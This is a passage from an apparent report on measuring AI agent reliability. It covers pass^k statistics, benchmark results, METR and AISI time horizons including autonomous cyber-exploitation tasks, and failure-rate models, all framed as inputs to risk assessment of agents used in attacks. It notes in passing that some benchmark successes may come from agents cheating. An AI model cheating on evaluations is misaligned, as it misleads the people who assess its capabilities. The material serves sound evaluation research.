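If all n attempts succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a success rate of at least 0.95 takes 59 attempts with no failures, or 93 with one. Supporting a rate of at least 0.99 takes 299 attempts with no failures, or 473 with one.

Few evaluations come close to these numbers. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts across 500 tasks and 12 set-ups, which is ten attempts per task in each set-up. If all ten succeed, that supports a success rate of at least 0.74. At the 2024 prices that Yao and colleagues report, 299 attempts at each of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

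Showing that an agent is unreliable takes far fewer attempts. Three failures in ten attempts rule out a pass^8 of 50% or more, at the same level of confidence.

Showing that an agent is highly reliable on average over a whole class of tasks takes fewer attempts. If the agent attempts 299 tasks drawn at random from the class, once each, and never fails, its average success rate over the class is at least 99% with 95% confidence. By Jensen's inequality, its average pass^8 is then at least 92%. The agent might still fail every time at one task in a hundred, so this doesn't establish that it is reliable at any particular task.

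*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian estimates instead. The evaluator starts with a prior, a judgement of how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected pass^8 is 17% after eight successes in ten attempts, 32% after nine and 58% after ten. This avoids the jump from 20% to 100% when one more attempt succeeds, but with so few attempts the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

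### More attempts or more tasks?

A benchmark average is uncertain because the agent may have been lucky in its attempts and because the benchmark may contain unusually easy or hard tasks. Extra attempts reduce only the uncertainty due to luck. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated results for 20 tasks of varying difficulty, with 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 attempts as separate evidence gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Allowing for the small number of tasks raises it to 7.3 points.

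Running each task more times does not remove the error in pass^k that comes from sampling a limited number of tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of all tasks of some kind and always fails at the rest. An evaluator who estimated its pass^8 from a random sample of 50 such tasks, the number of airline tasks in τ-bench, would have a standard error of 7 percentage points, however many times they ran each task. This error matters only if the evaluator wants to predict the agent's behaviour on tasks outside the sample.

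The number of attempts also depends on the comparison an evaluator wants to make. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on their 500 tasks, nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect a 2-point difference in average success, while a 1-point difference takes 36. Changes on individual tasks are much harder to confirm. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 507 business tasks before and after further training, with up to 40 attempts at each task. The observed success rate changed on 417 tasks, but the change was larger than chance would easily explain on only 164 of them. Some of those 164 are probably false alarms, because the comparison covered so many tasks at once.

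When k equals n, each task is either consistently solved or not, so evaluators can compare two set-ups by counting the tasks that change category. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks that stay the same. If the set-ups are equally reliable, about the same number of tasks should change in each direction.

### When attempts are not independent

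The formulas above assume independent attempts, and Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent ones to future work. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) examines a faulty calculation that breaks this assumption by treating each unit test of a program as a separate attempt. The calculation gave a pass@5 of 98% to an invented agent whose only program passed four of its ten tests, and 100% to another whose only program passed two of five. Both agents had made one attempt and, by the usual standard, failed.

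Attempts made under the same conditions can depend on each other. Suppose an agent always succeeds on days when its servers are quiet and 60% of the time on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its overall success rate is 80%. Eight attempts on eight randomly chosen days all succeed 17% of the time, but eight attempts on one randomly chosen day all succeed 51% of the time. This is Jensen's inequality again, with days in place of tasks. An evaluator who sees 59 successes in one afternoon has good evidence of a 95% success rate only for conditions like that afternoon's.

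The people an agent deals with can have the same effect. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, a customer-support agent passed the same task 50% of the time with some simulated personalities and 100% of the time with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a pass^8 measured over eight conversations with one type of customer would not apply to eight customers of different types.

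Evaluators can reduce these problems by starting every attempt in a fresh environment and spreading the attempts over different days and servers. They also have to keep the agent's settings fixed, because each configuration has its own success rate. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut an agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Where to draw the line between success and failure

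Pass^k requires each attempt to be marked as a success or failure, but many evaluations give partial credit. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks ranging from office work to video editing, scores each attempt between 0 and 1. Completing the task makes up 80% of the score and recovering from technical errors 20%, but any forbidden action reduces the score to zero. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75. Each agent attempts each task three times.

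A small change in the threshold can have a large effect on pass^k. Suppose an agent's scores on a task are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.70, it always passes. At 0.75, it passes 75% of attempts and its pass^3 is 42%. At 0.80, it passes 50% of attempts and its pass^3 is 12.5%, even though its average score is still 0.8.

Ye and colleagues checked whether the threshold affects their ranking of 14 models. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The pass^3 ranking at a threshold of 0.75 had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking at 0.70 and 0.93 with the ranking at 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.80 at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.90 it was 0.74, which means that roughly one pair of models in eight changed order. Pass^3 was also more sensitive than the average score to the weights. When they gave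 completion and error recovery equal weight, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.93 for average scores but only 0.78 for pass^3, because attempts near the threshold moved across it.

A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but a risk assessment depends on the level of pass^k, which the correlations don't measure, and on whether the threshold matches what an attacker needs. An agent that steals 70% of a customer database might be scored as a failure at a threshold of 0.75 but would still have done most of the damage.

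## How consistent are current agents when a task is repeated?

In a 2026 test of 17 agents by Ye and colleagues, the most consistent agent completed 75% of office tasks in all three attempts and 91% in at least one. The 161 tasks involve services such as email, calendars and to-do lists, and make up the "General" group of Claw-Eval, the researchers' 300-task benchmark. All the agents used the same tools and instructions, so the differences between their results come from the models.

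| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 70.8% | 57.8% | 13.0 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 72.7% | 57.1% | 15.6 |
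| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| GLM 5V Turbo | 73.3% | 52.8% | 20.5 |
| MiMo V2 Omni | 75.2% | 52.2% | 23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.0% | 49.7% | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 48.4% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 42.2% | 29.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.1% | 36.6% | 30.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 34.8% | 6.8% | 28.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same pass@3, but Opus completed 71% of the tasks every time and Gemini only 56%. An assessor who saw only the pass@3 scores would rate them as equal.

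Ye and colleagues added three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to see how much room for improvement the benchmark still had. Each beat its predecessor on both pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) and pass^3 (success in all three), but pass@3 rose more. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, pass@3 rose by 10.5 points and pass^3 by 4.4. As a result, pass@3 overstated how often the newer models succeeded in all three attempts by more than it had for their predecessors.

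Consistency also depends on the kind of task. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass^3 on the 101 tasks with video, images or documents, at 25.7%, though it completed 55.5% of them at least once. The amount of reasoning an agent does can matter as much as the kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on General tasks was 32% at its lowest reasoning setting and 56% at its highest, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 58% and 62%. So a low pass^3 can reflect a low reasoning setting, which an attacker could raise.

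### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Claude Opus 4.6's average score on the General tasks had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across the three runs, yet it passed about 16 of the 161 tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each, and their results show how a small difference in wording can decide whether a run succeeds. Two runs of a Qwen model on the same repair task, both at temperature 0, began with the same 93 tokens. One run then continued with a phrase about searching for a piece of code, searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other continued with a phrase about checking the source code, searched a whole directory, found the right location and solved the task.

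Setting the temperature to 0 only made repeated runs diverge later. For one model, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The spread in overall scores did not shrink, and in one set-up the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results also suggest that stronger agents are more consistent. An agent built on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five (pass^5). The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 27 points, compared with 37 for the weaker DeepSWE-preview agent described earlier. The paper's headline gap of 24.9 points instead refers to the largest rise from a single attempt to best-of-5.

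Unreliable tools make agents less consistent too. Ye and colleagues made the simulated services fail at random, with error messages or delays, in up to 60% of calls. The three models in their main experiment still solved most tasks at least once in three tries, and pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three tries, fell by as much as 24 points. Even Opus 4.6, which held up best, fell to a pass^3 of 56.5%.

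### Has reliability improved over time?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found only small gains from older to newer models. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest came out in March 2024 and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in spring 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were the 165 questions in the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, and warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise success.

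Researchers conclude that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though their capability improved rapidly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some attempts.

This is weaker evidence about pass^k than it sounds. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
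- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with tool errors, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

Only one-ninth of the score depends on whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, so pass^k could rise a lot while the score stays flat. An attacker may not care about other parts of the score, such as whether an agent follows the same steps each time or predicts its own failures.

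Two of the three robustness measures were also close to their maximum for most models, leaving little room for improvement. The test of tool errors may have been too easy. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but according to their pseudocode the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. Only about 2% of calls would have ended in an error the agent had to handle.

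### Why outcome consistency cannot replace pass^k

Rabanser and colleagues also report outcome consistency separately, and found it low for all models. Their formula is:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, which gives a score of 0.04.

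The formula treats repeated failure in the same way as repeated success:

| Success rate (p) | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent that always fails gets full marks. If it improves until it succeeds half the time, its outcome consistency drops from 1 to 0, although it has become more dangerous on any task where success does harm. (With only five attempts, luck inflates the score as well. An agent with p = 0.5 would average 0.2 instead of 0.)

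Claw-Eval's results show that this is a practical problem. For three attempts, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 on a task is 3p(1 − p), which is three-quarters of the amount by which outcome consistency falls below 1, so outcome consistency can be calculated from the gaps in the table above. Nemotron 3 Super scores 0.63 and DeepSeek V3.2 scores 0.61, even though DeepSeek completed 42% of the tasks every time and Nemotron only 7%. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, outcome consistency fell from 0.87 to 0.79 while pass^3 rose from 71% to 75%.

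Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Some of the effect may also be repeated failure, which is the explanation they offer for models whose consistency rose on GAIA's harder questions. The finding therefore does not show that a small model is more likely to get through a hazard pathway that needs unbroken success.

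### Flawed tasks in τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. τ-bench's developers had revised each task until they believed it had only one correct outcome, but they were apparently wrong about many of the airline tasks.

If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly fails every time, which lowers its pass^k but raises its outcome consistency. Ambiguous instructions tend to lower both, because the agent may choose the expected reading in some attempts and not in others. Rabanser and colleagues found much higher success rates on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, but consistency was not reliably better.

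The flawed tasks could lower pass^k substantially. If all 24 were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would have a pass^k of 52%. Older airline results, such as GPT-4o's 35% on single attempts, therefore probably understate what the agents could do, which makes them falsely reassuring in a risk assessment. The 26 remaining tasks give only a rough measure, since each is worth almost 4 percentage points.

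### A doubtful figure: 97% against 34%

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) states that empirical testing shows an agent may have a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. This gap is much larger than any in Claw-Eval, but the paper cites another source for the numbers and does not name the agent or the tasks.

The figures are exactly what the formulas give for an assumed 70% success rate. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance of three successes is 0.7³, or 34.3%. A real benchmark would produce this pair only if the agent had almost the same 70% chance on every task. In practice, tasks vary in difficulty, which narrows the gap between the two figures. The gap here is 63 points, while the widest in any of Claw-Eval's three task groups is 47 points, for MiMo V2 Omni on 38 dialogue tasks. The pair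 should be treated as a worked example unless someone can produce the test runs behind it.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues say that current models are far from a 100% success rate on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but disagree with people who think reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. When an agent sometimes fails, its success rate alone doesn't show whether it fails on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can identify and guard against, or fails unpredictably. An agent that does well on a benchmark may also do much worse when someone rewords the instructions.

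An average success rate of about 60%, such as GPT-4o's on τ-bench, is compatible with a wide range of pass^8 values, but the range narrows as the average rises. At an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and at 99% it can only be from 92% to 99%. Reporting pass^8 alongside the average is therefore informative for most of the agents and tasks in these studies, but it adds less as success rates approach 100%.

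The argument about harder benchmarks also matters less for assessing risk than for testing products. A new benchmark does not make a particular company's network harder to break into. If agents come to succeed at that task 99% of the time under realistic conditions, a single-attempt score will be nearly enough to assess that risk, however they score on newer benchmarks.

### What office tasks show about hazardous ones

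These results give good reason to expect that an agent's attempts at a hazardous task will also vary, because the same models would carry them out and small differences early in a run could grow in the same way. But they don't show how often the agent would succeed. Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 was 71% on General tasks but 25% on tasks with video, images or documents, so consistency does not transfer reliably even between harmless tasks. Hazardous tasks may also take much longer, which itself affects success.

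Office benchmarks also count some things as failures that an attacker would not. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list has three people called Zhang, so the agent should ask which one is meant. Nine of the 14 models in the main experiment scored zero in all three attempts, because messaging any of them without asking broke a safety rule. An email scammer might be happy to reach all three. Claw-Eval has such rules in 86 of its 300 tasks, and τ-bench also requires agents to follow company policy. A low pass^k on such tasks can therefore reflect carelessness about rules as well as a lack of skill.

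Hazardous tasks could also be harder because an agent may refuse a harmful request in some attempts, and defenders may respond to its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues tested only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

A person who checks an agent's work can also make up for its inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely use unreliable coding assistants because they can check the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A criminal can also check an agent's work, so a low pass^k is less reassuring when a skilled person supervises the attack.

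## How does reliability change as a task gets longer?

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the tasks they can handle are much shorter when higher reliability is required. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 completes about half of software tasks that would take a human expert 2 hours 17 minutes, but reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take the expert about 26 minutes or less.

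Most hazard pathways are chains of different steps, so tests on tasks of different lengths resemble them more closely than repeated attempts at one task do. These tests can also show whether p^k is a good estimate of a long operation's chance of success or too pessimistic.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks it for new models. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

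METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For the other tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Each agent then attempts each task about six to eight times. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

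METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In the notation that METR (2026) uses in a review of its own modelling choices, the curve is equivalent to:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

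80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A lower β flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons. GPT-5's horizons correspond to a β of about 0.83.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

The table shows both horizons for five models. The first four used METR's original task set and Claude Mythos Preview used the larger one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
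|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 19% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | about 30 min | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only a minute longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concludes that the model mainly improved on longer tasks. The 50% figure alone would suggest a large gain in dependable work, but the 80% figure doesn't show one.

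All these numbers have wide margins of error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for the 50% horizon and 9 to 80 minutes for the 80% horizon. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

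The 80% horizon depends heavily on results from very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by flattening along its whole length. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the agent's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. Across other reasonable curves, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

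The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. An 80% horizon of 26 minutes falls within that flat range, where a small change in an agent's ability can change the horizon a lot. Fithian concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

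### Cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports 80% horizons for a set of tasks closer to real attacks. An agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by working out how a compiled program operates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, and estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

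Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon.

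These results weaken any general claim that agents can't do long tasks reliably, since the agents completed tasks of a full working day without a recorded failure. But six tasks are a small sample, and there are few human timings for them. The tasks are also self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

### METR's composite agent

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a measured example of how much a best-of score can inflate a time horizon. To find the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR calculated a result for a hypothetical "composite" agent that does as well on each task as whichever real agent did best on it.

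The composite agent had a 50% horizon of about 10 hours, 3.7 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR left out tasks that might be faulty, these horizons rose to 15 hours 35 minutes for the composite and 3 hours 28 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says the composite result is biased upwards because it uses the luckiest agent on each task, chosen after the results were known, and because some successes may come from cheating. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that came close to this with only one attempt per task.

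Like pass@k, the composite assumes that someone can tell which result is right, though it chooses between agents rather than between attempts by one agent. METR did this by looking up the best score. An attacker could do much the same by running several models on the same problem and testing their output, but not if they had to pick one model in advance.

Where the composite figure overstates what agents can do, they may soon reach it. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its tracker in November 2025. In February 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the larger task set.

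### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains, however much of the task it has already done. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant rate gives:

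S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is again the 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete eight-hour tasks about 17% of the time (0.8^8), as if it had to succeed at eight one-hour tasks in a row. Under this model, pass^k describes both long tasks and repeated ones.

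Ord reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. If so, agents must be poor at recovering from their own mistakes. He judged that the formula, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two, but he did not run a formal statistical comparison.

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. For the models that followed, the 80% horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon or less.

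Human experts did not fit the formula even in Ord's first paper. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, while his formula squares it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data might combine people of different ability.

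### Hamilton's falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. It uses the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how machine parts wear out, and in terms of the 50% horizon it is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^s)

The new number, s, is called the shape, and setting it to 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate. If s is above 1, the failure rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If s is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour has a better chance of getting through the second than it had of getting through the first.

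Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. The human figure predicts a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which fits the results well. Larger models had much lower failure rates overall, but their shape was no closer to the human one.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord accepts the result and writes that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. He notes that a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits better, so the fit alone would not have persuaded him, but every model had a shape value significantly below 1. He puts the typical value for agents at about 0.6.

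The next table compares the formulas. The first three columns give each horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon, and the last gives the success rate on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon.

| Formula | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 10 times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/70 | 0.1% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 (agents) | 1/7 | 1/23 | 1/1,160 | 6% |
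| Weibull, shape 0.37 (humans) | 1/21 | 1/163 | 1/93,000 | 20% |
| METR's curve, fitted to GPT-5's two horizons | 1/5 | 1/14 | 1/250 | 13% |

The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are a little under a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. This ratio lies between the first two rows and corresponds to a shape of about 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is only a rough check, because METR reads both horizons off its own curve and doesn't observe the 80% horizon directly. The Opus 4.5 result puzzled Ord because Hamilton's fit to the model's full results gave a shape similar to that of other agents, despite the unusually wide gap between its two horizons.

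GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes with a constant failure rate, 33 seconds on METR's curve, and 7 seconds on a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Ord reports a wider gap, with the Weibull 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the figure from METR's type of curve. The size of the gap depends on the agent and on how the analyst fits the curves. If both curves pass exactly through GPT-5's two horizons, the gap is a factor of two.

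It isn't clear from the data which formula is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for the other seven. When METR later tested how well various curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the best was a version of its own curve with the same steepness for every model. The Weibull did about as well as METR's standard version. The formulas differ mainly at very high and very low success rates, where there are few results. Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart at the highest success rates. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for similar reasons. It would need many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If agents fail even 1% of trivial tasks through simple lapses, they have no 99% horizon.

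### What a falling failure rate means for risk

A failure rate that falls during a task makes agents less reliable than Ord's first model suggested on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and more reliable on longer ones. The higher reliability on longer tasks deserves more attention in a risk assessment, because a serious attack may take far longer than the tasks an agent usually completes.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours and an attack would take an expert 80 hours. With a constant failure rate, the agent would succeed in about 1 in 1,000 campaigns. With a shape parameter of 0.6, it would succeed in about 1 in 16. In the second case, an assessor who applied p^k to the length of the task would underestimate the threat, putting the agent's chance of success too low by a factor of about 65. These figures are extrapolations, since METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

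Models also tend to reach high reliability at a given task length some time after they reach 50%. If the failure rate falls by the same factor at all lengths, horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, if the best model's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, the best 80% horizon would reach that length in about 10 months. This roughly happened with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes METR published in August 2025. Nine months later, METR added Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of over 3 hours. Going from 50% to 99% at the same length would take about two years if the failure rate is constant throughout a task, and three and a half years with a shape of 0.6, if the trend lasted that long.

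### Does the failure rate really fall?

METR gives agents separate tasks of different lengths, and Hamilton infers that agents become more dependable as they work by comparing success rates on the short and long tasks. None of these studies observed that change within a single task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant.

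Suppose half the tasks in a set are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Overall, an agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If these rates are treated as a single survival curve, the chance of failure is 42% in the first hour, 23% in the second and about 8% in the eighth. The failure rate seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Hamilton notes that a task's length can't be separated from its difficulty in the data.

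METR's results suggest that success rates differ widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed at random at a constant rate, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. However, six successes in six attempts show only that the success rate is at least 0.61, with 95% confidence.

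The two explanations have different consequences for an attacker. If agents become more dependable as they work, an intrusion that has survived its first day is more likely to survive its second. If tasks differ in difficulty, an attack can still fail on the one kind of work the agent can't do. But an attacker who can choose among many targets and methods could avoid that work and have a much better chance of success than the average curve suggests.

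Results from OpenAI's own research work are similar to those from METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, 46% would fall to about 21% when the length doubled. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, where a constant rate predicts 5%. Both declines correspond to a shape of about 0.45. Again, the mix of different kinds of task may account for much of the difference from a constant rate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

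OpenAI's figures also put the 50% horizon for the company's real work at a few hours at most, whereas METR had measured at least 16 hours on its own tasks months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Progress looks better at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents were more likely to complete a four-to-eight-hour task in October than a two-to-four-hour task in March, so the task length they could handle at those rates more than doubled in seven months.

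### Can an agent buy reliability back?

An agent can check its work, try again, or produce several answers and take a vote. These methods can help a great deal if the agent can divide a task into small steps with clear answers.

With three votes, the majority is right if all three answers are right or if exactly two are. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

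When every step in a chain has to be right, the benefit grows as the chain gets longer. The table assumes that errors are independent and, as the worst case, that all wrong answers to a step are the same.

| Answers per step, each 90% likely to be right | One step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 42% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

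Under the same assumptions, 25 answers per step would give an 85% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. An agent's single-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many steps in a row it could complete if it can answer each question several times.

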